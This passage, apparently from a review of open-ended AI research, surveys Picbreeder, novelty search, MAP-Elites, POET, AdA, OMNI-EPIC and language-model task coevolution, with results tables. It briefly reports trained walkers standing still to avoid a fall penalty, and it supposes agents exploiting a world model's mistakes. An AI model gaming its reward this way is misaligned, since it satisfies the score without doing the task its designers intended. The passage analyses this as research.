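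In its first three years, Picbreeder accumulated more than 7,500 published images, 827 of them by the researchers. People who breed images alone usually tire after 10 to 20 generations, but the average published image on Picbreeder had about 151 generations of ancestry, because 88 percent of images started from an earlier one. Most of the top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated, so a site that kept only top-rated images would have discarded the parents of most of its later successes.

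One of Picbreeder's best-known images is a skull that took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and visitors chose them for their own appeal. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether the same algorithm could find the Skull and five other images from the site again when each was a fixed target. A program replaced the human visitor and selected the images that most closely matched the target in shade and in the differences between neighbouring pixels. Each run had a population of 150, compared with 15 on the website, and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

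| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Even the successful runs produced clumsy networks, with two to four times as much structure as the originals for the two simplest targets. Woolley and Stanley explain that selecting for resemblance rewards small local patches, while the original lineages had settled broad features such as symmetry early. They also argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make matters worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and would score even lower.

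The comparison favours Picbreeder in one respect, because the researchers chose targets that its users had already found. Users found the Skull once, and Woolley and Stanley say that evolving it again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person. The experiment therefore shows that aiming for the Skull is a poor way to produce it, but doesn't show that breeding without a goal would reliably produce it. Woolley and Stanley suggest judging a search by whether it consistently produces interesting artifacts of any kind.

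Picbreeder's record by that standard is good but mixed. Visitors bred recognisable faces, cars, insects and landscapes, but images with longer ancestries were hardly better liked (the correlation with ratings was only 0.09). According to Stanley in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the site had almost 10,000 images and more than 1,000 users after seven years. That implies about 2,500 new images a year at first and roughly 600 a year later. The decline could equally be due to visitors losing interest or to a shortage of new images. Picbreeder also depended on people to select images.

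### Novelty search

Novelty search replaces human choice with a measure of difference. Researchers first decide how to describe a candidate's behaviour, for example by the place where a robot ends up. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It runs each candidate and records the description of its behaviour.
2. It measures how far that description lies from those of the current population and an archive of earlier candidates.
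3. It breeds from the candidates with the most unusual behaviour.
4. It adds a candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.

The novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours, μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>*k*</sub>:

ρ(*x*) = (1 / *k*) Σ dist(*x*, μ<sub>*i*</sub>)

Suppose robots move along a corridor, and the archive contains robots that stopped 1, 2, 3 and 9 metres from the start. The exit is on the other side of the corridor wall, level with the 3-metre mark, and robots can reach it only by going round the wall at the far end. The table compares three new robots, using *k* = 2 and, for simplicity, only neighbours in the archive.

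| Robot | Stops at | Distances to the two nearest neighbours | Novelty | Straight-line progress: distance from the 3-metre mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 m | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 6 m | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 12 m | 3 and 9 | 6 | 9 |

An algorithm that rewards closeness to the exit would breed from A, which is stuck behind the wall. Novelty search would breed from C, which has gone furthest towards the way round the wall. If the threshold is 2, B and C also enter the archive. Another robot that stops at 12 metres would then score only 1.5, so robots in the next generation have to do something else to score well.

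Lehman and Stanley tested the method in 2011 on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends near the exit. A neural network controlled each robot, using sensors for the distance to walls and the direction of the exit. Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behaviour only by its final position. The evolutionary algorithm started with small networks and gradually added to them. The methods they compared differed only in the basis for selection, and each had 40 runs per maze.

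| Selection based on | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search had to test 18,274 robots on average, while objective-based search had to test 56,334. In the hard maze, rewarding progress was no better than choosing at random. Successful novelty search runs in that maze tested about 35,000 robots.

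Lehman and Stanley then varied the description of behaviour. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path instead of only the last one did not make the results significantly worse. Dividing the hard maze into a four-by-four grid, so that the algorithm could distinguish only 16 behaviours, made the search about three times slower, but it was still far better than pursuing the exit. When they described behaviour only by closeness to the exit, however, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Under that description, a robot in a dead end is identical to one at the same distance from the exit on the correct route, so a stepping stone can fail to count as novel.

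They also removed two of the outer walls, so robots could score well on novelty by wandering ever farther outside the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and the objective-based search in 2. Novelty search had worked in the enclosed mazes partly because the walls left robots few ways to reach new places without learning to navigate.

The maze results are strong evidence that novelty search can find a good solution to a deceptive problem, but much weaker evidence of open-endedness, because an enclosed maze has a limited range of stopping places. Once the archive covers the floor, no new position is far enough from the others to exceed a fixed threshold. Recording whole paths allows more variety, but Stanley and colleagues point out that this can consist of jittery trajectories that nobody would find interesting.

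Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that their idea of open-endedness differs from the usual one, which emphasizes adaptive novelty, because novelty search rewards any measurable difference. A robot that falls over in a new way scores well until the archive contains enough similar falls.

### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity algorithms combine novelty with a measure of performance. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. Researchers choose a few features and divide each into ranges, which creates a grid of cells. Each cell holds the best artifact found so far with that combination of features, called its "elite". The algorithm picks an elite, mutates it and tests the result. It places the new artifact in the matching cell if that cell is empty or if the artifact performs better than the current elite.

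For walking robots, the features might be body height and step length. Dividing each feature into ten ranges gives a grid of 100 cells. Suppose the score is the distance walked, and one cell holds a robot that walks 8 metres. A new robot that belongs in the same cell but walks 6 metres is discarded, while a robot that walks only 2 metres is kept if its cell is empty. This keeps poor but unusual designs, and later robots in other cells may descend from them.

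The resulting collection can be useful in itself. Antoine Cully, Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Mouret used MAP-Elites to evolve a large repertoire of gaits for a robot. If the robot was damaged, it could search the repertoire for a gait that still worked.

Once all 100 cells of the grid are full, the algorithm can still replace elites with better ones but cannot add another kind. Smaller cells would let it keep smaller differences in height and step length, but Banzhaf and colleagues would count these only as variation. Someone would have to think of climbing and add it to the grid before the algorithm could reward a robot for it.

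Even algorithms that favour variety run out of possibilities, so Stanley and colleagues argued that a more open-ended system must create new problems as well as new solutions. Trees, for example, were a solution to the problem of survival, but they also created an opportunity for giraffes. The next section describes POET and OMNI, which apply this idea.

### A minimal criterion

Selection can also work without ranking anyone. Under a minimal criterion, every individual that meets a threshold may reproduce, however much better the others perform. On Earth, the threshold is roughly to survive and make a copy of oneself. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, made this the first of four conditions that they considered necessary for open-ended evolution:

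- Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they reproduce, and meeting it must be nontrivial. The first individual must therefore already meet it.
- The evolution of new individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion, as trees did for giraffes.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world. A designer could not choose for them, because many of the opportunities do not exist when the run begins.
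- The possible size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

Soros and Stanley deliberately left out competition and fitness, since ranking individuals could eliminate stepping stones. The threshold still has to be set at a suitable level, because trivial individuals take over if it is too easy to meet and few variants survive if it is too hard. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) treats strictness as a way to control the speed of evolution, which matters because experiments have much less time and space than nature.

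Soros built Chromaria to test the conditions. Each creature is a patch of coloured pixels, with one neural network-like structure encoding its appearance and another encoding its behaviour. It starts in the centre of a white world with coloured borders, senses the colours around it and has one chance to plant itself. If the colours at the spot it chooses are similar enough to its own, it joins a queue of parents that take turns reproducing. Otherwise, the program removes it. Creatures that plant successfully stay in the world for the rest of the run, so later creatures can plant on them.

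The 2014 experiment tested only the second condition. In the control runs, creatures could not sense one another, so the borders and background remained the only places to plant. Soros and Stanley ran five normal and five control runs in each of two worlds, for 50,000 reproductions each. In every normal run, the population spread beyond its starting area and new colour groups appeared, including mostly black creatures that formed a ring in one world. None of the control populations spread in this way.

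They measured diversity by how much the creatures' positions varied at ten points along their journeys. In one world, the average variance was 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the control runs. In the other, it was 1,579 in the normal runs and 625 in the control runs. Both differences were statistically significant. Part of this gap is expected because creatures that can plant only near the borders have fewer places to go. The new colour groups are better evidence because they show creatures using opportunities that earlier creatures had created.

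The experiment and Soros's later MODES controls show that at least three of the conditions matter in Chromaria, but those conditions might not be necessary in other worlds. By 2017, Stanley had relaxed the third condition, allowing that individuals might not need to choose their interactions if each could interact with all the others.

Soros and Stanley did not claim that the four conditions are enough for open-endedness. Tierra came close to meeting them, since its programs had to copy themselves and created opportunities for one another, but it stalled anyway.

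Jonathan Brant and Stanley applied a minimal criterion outside artificial life worlds in 2017. They evolved mazes together with the robots that navigate them, and each population had to meet a threshold that depended on the other. The mazes grew more complex and the robots kept solving them. Stanley and colleagues imagined that a billion-year run might produce mazes the size of the solar system, but they were unsure whether this would count as open-endedness in the most ambitious sense.

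### Foundation models as judges

Novelty search needs a way to decide which differences matter, and on Picbreeder people did this by eye. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead used CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of images and captions. CLIP converts each image or piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images generally receive similar embeddings, as do an image and a caption that fits it. Kumar and colleagues used these embeddings in place of human judgments of similarity.

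Their method, ASAL, searches for the rules and starting conditions of a simulation. It does this in three ways. It can look for a simulation that matches a written description, for a set of simulations that differ from one another, or for a single simulation that keeps producing new images. For the last of these, ASAL compares the image at each time *T* with every earlier image and records the closest match. It then chooses the settings θ that make the average closest match as weak as possible:

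minimise the average over *T* of max<sub>*T*′ < *T*</sub> similarity(image<sub>*T*</sub>, image<sub>*T*′</sub>)

If an image has similarities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.97 to three earlier ones, only the 0.97 counts. A simulation that alternates between two very different scenes scores badly because each scene has appeared before.

Kumar and colleagues tried ASAL on five kinds of simulation, including flocks of bird-like agents and Lenia. Lenia is a version of Conway's Game of Life with continuous space, time and cell states, and its patterns often look like microscopic organisms. ASAL found new flocking patterns and new self-organising Lenia cells. It also found cellular automata that Kumar and colleagues describe as open-ended like the Game of Life.

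"Open-ended" here means a high score over a run of limited length. The score doesn't include the learnability condition that Hughes and colleagues require, so a simulation that switched arbitrarily between unrelated scenes could do well. ASAL also scores only what is visible. In a simulation like Tierra, the score might not reflect the evolution of a parasite if the picture of the soup hardly changed.

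Another approach is to learn the description from the simulation itself. In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, Lorantos and Spector (2025) used a neural network to compress Lenia patterns into short descriptions. They ranked the patterns by how stable they were, how much they differed from the average and how few others had similar descriptions. Compared with selecting for stability alone, this increased the diversity of the final patterns by 0.91 percent and reduced their complexity by 1.06 percent, on average over 50 trials. The differences were statistically significant but very small. Kumar and colleagues warn that a network trained only on images from one simulation may not learn the distinctions people care about.

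### A judge that never changes

In both novelty search and ASAL, the record of earlier artifacts grows while the way of comparing them stays the same. In ASAL, CLIP gives an image the same embedding throughout a search. There are so many distinguishable embeddings that a search is unlikely to run out of them. A more immediate problem is that the search never rewards differences that CLIP ignores, and it may keep rewarding differences that people no longer find interesting.

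Human judges, by contrast, can change their preferences and disagree with one another. A Picbreeder visitor who has seen hundreds of faces may start to prefer something else, and another visitor may branch from an image that the first found dull. Kumar and colleagues cite Picbreeder when they suggest that open-endedness may depend on the right representation, but Picbreeder's open-endedness may equally have depended on its many judges, whose preferences differed and changed. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* takes a step toward such changing preferences by using a judge that trains on each image it receives.

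Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, kept CLIP fixed but changed the target. In their method, ASAL++, a second model watches a video of the current Lenia simulation and describes what should evolve next. ASAL then starts from that simulation and searches for one that matches the description. The second model was Gemma-3, a small model with about four billion parameters, and they ran eight rounds from each of nine starting descriptions.

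In one version, each simulation had to match only the newest description. Novelty within a simulation, calculated as one minus the closest match, averaged 0.052 and rose by 0.009 between the first and last rounds. The patterns varied widely between rounds, but later ones often looked nothing like earlier ones, so there was little sign that discoveries built on one another. In the other version, each simulation had to pass through all the descriptions so far. The stages were more coherent, but novelty did not measurably increase, and some searches got stuck. In a run that began with "a flower", Gemma-3 repeated the word "fragment" in the last four rounds.

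Baid and colleagues suggest that the list of earlier descriptions biased the model towards similar ones, and that making its output more random could help. A larger model might also repeat itself less. Their scores compare images only within one simulation, so they cannot show whether successive rounds kept producing new things. But the repeated word shows that a search can become repetitive even when its target can change, if the same model keeps choosing the target.

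In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) left it to people to revise the search. In Flow-Lenia, the total amount of matter stays constant and each piece of matter carries its own rules, so different kinds of patterns can compete in one world. The program picks target values for measurements such as evolutionary activity and compressibility. It then finds the earlier simulation that came closest, mutates its settings and runs a new simulation with them. This covered significantly more of the range of measurements than random search.

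The measurements stayed fixed during the search. Afterwards, Michel and colleagues selected a varied set of the worlds and reran them at six sizes and for seven lengths of time. Some of the larger worlds formed coherent structures too big to fit in the worlds of the original search. Michel and colleagues propose using such findings to redesign the next search, with researchers inspecting the archive and deciding which directions to pursue.

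## Generating new problems to solve

Novelty search and MAP-Elites slow down once they have covered a maze or filled a grid, because neither can make a new maze. A learning agent can also run out of useful tasks. It improves by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, so it needs tasks on which its results vary. Suppose a robot tries ten times to clear a gap and earns one point for each success. It scores 0 every time if the gap is far too wide and 1 every time if the gap is tiny. Either way, it can't tell from the scores which changes to its movements would help. It can learn from a gap that it clears three times in ten, but only until that gap becomes easy too.

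A curriculum is a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. To design one by hand, people have to know beforehand which skills lead to which others, and the stepping-stone argument suggests that they will often guess wrong. In an automatic curriculum, a program selects or creates tasks to suit what the agent can currently do.

### POET

Brant and Stanley's mazes evolved together with the robots that solved them. However, a new maze survived only if an existing robot could solve it immediately, and nothing pushed the robots to improve on a maze they had solved. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) added training in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, which keeps a population of obstacle courses and pairs each course with a walker that practises on it.

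The walker is a simulated two-legged robot in a two-dimensional world. A small neural network reads its sensors and drives the motors in its hips and knees. The walker gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or wasting effort, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points. A short list of numbers describes each course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps, and ground roughness.

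A run begins with one flat course and an untrained walker. POET then repeats four operations:

1. *Mutate.* It takes courses whose walkers score at least 200 and makes up to 512 altered copies, for example with wider gaps.
2. *Admit.* It tests a walker on each copy and rejects the copy if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it gives priority to those least like earlier courses. When the population outgrows its limit of 20, the oldest courses leave.
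3. *Train.* Each walker practises on its own course. The training method, evolution strategies, tries 512 slightly different versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the versions that scored well.
4. *Transfer.* At regular intervals, POET tries every walker on the other courses, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a visitor does better than the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

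Training on a harder course can improve a walker's performance on an easier one. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle forward in a crouch, since it didn't need to stand to move over flat ground. At iteration 400, POET created a similar course with small stumps, where a copy of this walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course. With further training it scored 349 there, while the crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

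In each of three runs, POET made almost 19,000 attempts to replace a resident walker, and about half of those attempts succeeded. Wang and colleagues called a course "extremely challenging" if it had at least 1.2 times the stump size, 2 times the gap size and 4.5 times the roughness of a standard hard version of the task. POET solved such courses in all three runs, but it solved none with transfer switched off.

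### Comparison with direct training

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a walker could learn POET's courses without POET. They took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch with the same method, for up to 16,000 steps.

| Course | Best score in five direct runs | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | 230 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 | 230 |
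| High stumps | 13.6 | 230 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 | 230 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 | 230 |

The new walkers typically learned to advance to the first serious obstacle and stand still, which avoided the penalty for falling.

A curriculum that led straight to the target did better. It started with flat ground and gradually made the obstacles more like those of the target course, moving to the next course whenever the walker scored 200. Wang and colleagues gave it as much training as POET had used on the target course and its ancestors. Walkers trained this way often solved courses that met one of the three conditions for difficulty, but they fell well short on those that met two or three.

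As in the Picbreeder experiment, the researchers chose targets that the open-ended system had already reached. The results are strong evidence that POET's branching route helped it solve these courses, but they don't show how often it would solve a hard course that someone else chose in advance. Wang and colleagues accept that success on such a course isn't guaranteed.

### Enhanced POET and the ANNECS count

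The original POET described each course with a list of numbers, and could only enlarge or combine a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small network that calculates the height of the ground at each point along the course, the same kind of network that Picbreeder uses to draw images. Mutations can add parts to the network, so in theory it can produce any landscape.

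The old measure of novelty no longer worked because it compared lists of numbers. The new one compares how the walkers rank on each course. Suppose a run has produced three walkers. On each course, the best walker gets 0.5, the middle one 0 and the worst −0.5. Walker C lifts one leg high, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it over stumps.

| Course | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C |
|---|---|---|---|
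| Flat | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gently sloping | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stumps | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The distance between the flat and sloping courses is zero, although they look different, because they favour the same walkers. The distance between the flat course and the stumps is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. As in novelty search, a course's novelty is its average distance from its nearest neighbours, here five. With the original kinds of obstacle, producing equally varied and difficult courses took 82 percent more training with this measure than with the hand-designed one. But this measure does not refer to stumps or gaps, so researchers could use it for quite different tasks.

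Enhanced POET also made it harder for an agent from one environment to replace the agent in another. The incoming agent must beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after an extra training step. In tests on the original obstacles, the share of agents that were replaced fell from 50 to 22 percent, and POET achieved similar results with about a fifth less training.

Wang and colleagues again compared POET with direct training, using fifteen hard courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. They tried two training methods, each from scratch and with a curriculum that gradually raised the ground from flat to its full height. With the same computing budget as POET, these methods solved some early courses but did significantly worse on the middle and late ones. Direct training solved none of the late courses.

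To measure whether a run was still inventing, they introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- It is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every walker the run has produced up to that point.
- The system eventually solves it.

If POET creates ten courses, seven of them meet the first condition, and POET later solves four of those seven, ANNECS rises by four. Courses that an existing walker can cross easily don't count, nor do courses that no walker can cross.

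The two versions of POET had similar curves at first. The original's levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version's rose almost linearly until the experiment ended at 60,000, slowing slightly after 30,000. Each curve is the median of five runs, and an enhanced run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to solve. They expect the enhanced version's curve to flatten eventually because there is a limit to what this walker can physically cross.

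A rising ANNECS curve is good evidence that a system is still finding problems at the edge of its abilities, but not that the problems are different in kind. A ridge slightly higher than any before it can add as much to the count as a course that requires a new way of moving, though Banzhaf and colleagues would call the higher ridge only variation. The count also depends on the training method, since a poor learner leaves solvable problems unsolved, and on where researchers set the difficulty thresholds. The shape of a curve is therefore more informative than its height, especially when comparing systems that solve different kinds of task.

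### AdA and automatic curricula

Google DeepMind's AdA selected its tasks from a very large pool rather than evolving them. The pool came from XLand, a simulated world in which a task combines a game, a physical layout and sometimes other players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. In some tasks these rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and can remember earlier attempts.

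The pool combined 500,000 games with 50,000 layouts, giving 25 billion tasks. Most were too hard or too easy to be useful at any one moment, so Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of choosing tasks by their learning potential.

No-op filtering runs the agent AdA ten times on a new task and compares its scores with those of an agent that does nothing. It accepts the task if the inactive agent scores low, AdA is not yet good at the task, and AdA's scores vary between runs and differ from the inactive agent's.

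Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. The best possible score is unknown, so the method estimates regret from the errors in AdA's predictions of reward. A new task enters the archive if its estimated regret is higher than the lowest in the archive.

Both methods produced much better agents than random selection did, and replay worked best, particularly when AdA had many attempts at each test task. The chosen tasks also became more complex during training, although neither method measures complexity. On 30 hand-designed test tasks, AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players.

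People could solve a test task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, and a curriculum can only select from the tasks in its pool.

Hughes and colleagues could only estimate AdA's time horizon, at about one month, because the original experiments did not measure novelty directly. Bauer and colleagues reported that AdA "had not reached convergence" after about five weeks, including a week spent training a smaller agent for it to imitate at first. Both accounts can be true, because an agent's scores can keep rising slowly after it stops acquiring new kinds of ability. Bauer and colleagues' results also support the view that the variety of tasks and the size of the network limited AdA. A pool of 25 billion tasks produced better agents than one of 200 million, and the difference was greater for a larger network.

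Regret can also guide the choice of opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which trains agents for two-player games such as laser tag and car racing. It keeps a separate store of high-regret environments for each opponent, because the environment and opponent that seem most instructive separately may not make the most instructive pair. As training went on, the laser tag arenas gained more walls and the racing tracks more sharp turns, but the rules of each game stayed the same.

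### Choosing tasks that are worth learning

In POET and AdA, people decided in advance what a task could contain, and a program searched for tasks of suitable difficulty. Many of their successors use language models to propose tasks or to judge whether they are worthwhile.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argued in *OMNI* that difficulty alone is not enough for choosing new problems. A household robot could forever learn slightly different ways to lay out cutlery, because each is learnable, even though almost all are pointless. Formulas for interestingness had not solved this problem, because agents found trivial ways to score well on them. Zhang and colleagues instead used a language model to judge which tasks were interesting, reasoning that it had been trained on a great deal of writing about what people find interesting or boring.

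OMNI estimates the agent's learning progress on each task, meaning how much its success rate has changed recently. The agent practises a task more often when its progress on that task is higher. A language model then receives a list of tasks the agent already does well and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the chance of choosing a task by 0.001 if the model predicts that people would find it boring.

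One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones that only required larger quantities (such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one), and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. If an agent were making equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the extremely difficult ones, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would lead it to spend 86 percent of its practice on boring tasks. With OMNI and a language model that labelled every task correctly, the share would be about 0.6 percent.

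OMNI outperformed both random selection and learning progress alone in Crafter and two other simulated worlds. The Crafter test was fairly easy for the judge, however, because Zhang and colleagues had defined boring tasks as numerical repeats, which a language model can recognise from their wording. Judging which of several unfamiliar tasks will turn out to be a stepping stone is harder, and the Crafter result provides little evidence about whether a language model can do it. The list of Crafter tasks was also fixed.

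### Writing environments as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list by having language models write each task as a program. The system keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have learned or failed to learn. It picks one at random, gives a language model the most similar tasks in the archive and prompts it for a new task that is interesting and learnable. A language model then writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five tries to fix it.

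Next, a language model compares the proposed task with the most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. If the task passes, an agent trains on it, starting from the skills of an agent that learned a similar task. When the agent fails, the language model can make the task easier or change the reward. If repeated attempts fail, the task enters the archive as a failure to inform later proposals.

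Faldor and colleagues first ran 200 iterations without training any agents, assuming that every task could be learned. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but later ones included moving platforms, buttons and levers. This run gives some evidence of the range of tasks the language model can generate, but it didn't test whether an agent could learn them.

The researchers also did five shorter runs of OMNI-EPIC with training, using a simulated R2D2 robot that could move, turn and jump. In the run described in detail, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. After agents had crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross it. When an agent failed on an obstacle course, the system created one with fewer obstacles.

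The weakest part was the test of success. In a study with 50 participants, people's judgements agreed with the test only 72.7 percent of the time. The agents may therefore not have learned all 16 tasks, and they may have succeeded at some tasks recorded as failures. Such errors can also mislead the language model, which uses the archive to determine what the agents are ready for.

ANNECS counts tasks that are new but trivial, so Faldor and colleagues extended it. Their version, ANNECS-OMNI, adds a third condition, that a language model rates the new task as interesting compared with those already solved. OMNI-EPIC's count rose throughout the runs and was significantly higher than in versions without the archive or the interestingness judgements. However, the runs were short, and the measure favours OMNI-EPIC because it scores tasks by the same sort of judgement that the system uses to select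 them. Human ratings would have been better evidence.

OMNI-EPIC can invent tasks its designers did not list, but only inside PyBullet, an existing physics simulator. The models that write and judge the tasks also do not learn during a run. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a future version could modify the simulator or write a new one, since a program can in principle describe any environment a computer can simulate.

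Learned world models are another alternative to a hand-written simulator. A world model is a neural network trained on data such as video to predict what will happen next, often in response to an agent's actions. An agent can practise inside these predictions. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues cited Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates playable environments, and suggested that combining such models with learned rewards could supply an open-ended curriculum of realistic tasks. Faldor and colleagues noted that the work on Genie generated environments but did not train agents in them or adjust their difficulty.

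Programmers don't have to specify every object in a world model, but if the model stops learning, the world is still limited to what it can predict. An agent could also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, such as a wall that disappears when the agent looks away, and this skill would work nowhere else. Hughes and colleagues mention the internet as an alternative source of tasks, with the advantage that people keep adding to it.

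### Evolving language models and their tasks together

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) applies POET's basic idea to language models. Its system, AC/DC, evolves a population of models alongside a population of written tasks in subjects such as science, programming and creative writing.

AC/DC creates new models by merging old ones. The starting models are versions of one base model with different further training, such as in mathematics or programming. AC/DC combines the changes that this training made to two parents' weights, then adds small random changes. It tests each new model on the current tasks and records which ones it solves. Selection favours models that solve many tasks, or that solve different tasks from the models that outperform them. A filter removes models that produce gibberish.

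A larger language model, called the scientist, writes the tasks. It takes an existing task and makes it harder, easier or different, depending on how many of the current models can solve it. Each new task comes with a program to score the answers. Another model checks that the task is new, and the scientist tries to solve it to uncover mistakes. AC/DC discards the task if no model in the population can solve it.

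Dai and colleagues selected groups of up to eight evolved models and tested them on standard benchmarks that AC/DC had not used. Their main measure was coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in the group answers correctly. If one model correctly answers only questions 1 and 2 out of four, and another only 2 and 3, each scores 50 percent but their coverage is 75 percent. They also had each group settle on one answer per question. The table shows average results for groups of eight across four model families.

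| Eight evolved models compared with | Difference in coverage | Difference with one chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| One general model, asked eight times | +2.04% | +1.05% |
| A larger model from the same family, asked once | +10.19% | −0.25% |
| GPT-4o, asked once | +2.99% | −7.17% |

In the coverage comparisons with the larger model and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, AC/DC gets eight chances and the other model gets one. AC/DC's advantage is small in the fairest comparison, which is with a general model that also gets eight chances. An experiment more relevant to open-endedness tested whether it helps to evolve the tasks along with the models. Groups of eight models had 3.62 percent better coverage when the tasks evolved too than when the models evolved on a fixed set of generated tasks, which suggests that changing the tasks was itself useful.

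Three expert reviewers also found the tasks reasonably original. They rated 97.8 percent of a sample of 47 as correct, 68.9 percent as unlike standard benchmarks and 37.8 percent as creative. In a sample of benchmark questions, they rated 10.2 percent as unlike standard benchmarks and 6.1 percent as creative.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that AC/DC can explore only a limited range because the scientist never changes. They also say that the evolved models mostly recombine abilities from the starting models instead of acquiring new knowledge. They suggest letting the evolved models write the tasks, and running the system for much longer to see whether it keeps innovating at the same rate.

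*COvolve* (Sygkounas and Hazra, 2026) makes the contest between problems and solutions more direct. Language models write both the environments and the agents' policies as code, creating environments to expose a policy's weaknesses and new policies to overcome them. To maintain performance on earlier environments, COvolve keeps a mixture of policies, weighted to do well across all the environments so far. In tests on driving, mazes and navigation, the environments became progressively more complex, but each experiment stayed within the kind of task the researchers had chosen.

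By 2026, practical AI agents were also being trained on tasks generated to suit the learner. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gradual move from fixed environments to ones that adapt to an agent's abilities. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) reviews task generators for using software tools, searching for information, operating computers and repairing code. Some generators adjust difficulty to the agent's success rate, as POET did, and others turn its failed attempts into new tasks. Several also write a program to check each solution. One system, RLAnything, revises the tasks, the agent and the reward together, so the standard of success can change during training.

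One model could also both write the problems and learn from them, so that the problem writer improves along with the learner. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that work through a computer's command line, promises results from this approach in a future version. Such a model could exceed the limits of a fixed task writer like AC/DC's scientist. But its misunderstandings could affect both the problems and the tests, so it would still need an independent check that its solutions work.

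## Language models as a source of new variants

A system that selects well and keeps posing new problems still needs a supply of variants. Tierra and POET produced them through random changes. Such changes break most ordinary programs, so Ray designed a more tolerant language for Tierra. Genetic programming, a form of evolutionary computation that evolves programs, avoids many of these failures by treating a program as a tree and replacing one branch with a randomly generated one. The result usually runs, but the new branch is generated without regard to the program's purpose.

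Suppose a program adds up the prices in a shopping basket, and a useful change would be to add a discount for large orders. The discount needs a new condition and a matching calculation, and neither helps without the other. Random changes would have to produce both at once, but a language model can write both in one step because its training data contain many programs with similar features.

Hughes and colleagues therefore describe language models as "general mutation operators", able to produce variations on almost any written example. According to *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026), Joel Lehman and colleagues showed in 2022 that the idea works for programs. Many systems have used it since, including Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, covered in the next section. Lehman's system already included a quality-diversity algorithm, and later ones added archives or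 rejected near-duplicates. The designers of these systems evidently did not expect the model to supply enough variety by itself.

### The fixed-dataset argument

Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be open-ended under their definition, which requires artifacts to be both novel and learnable. The argument runs as follows:

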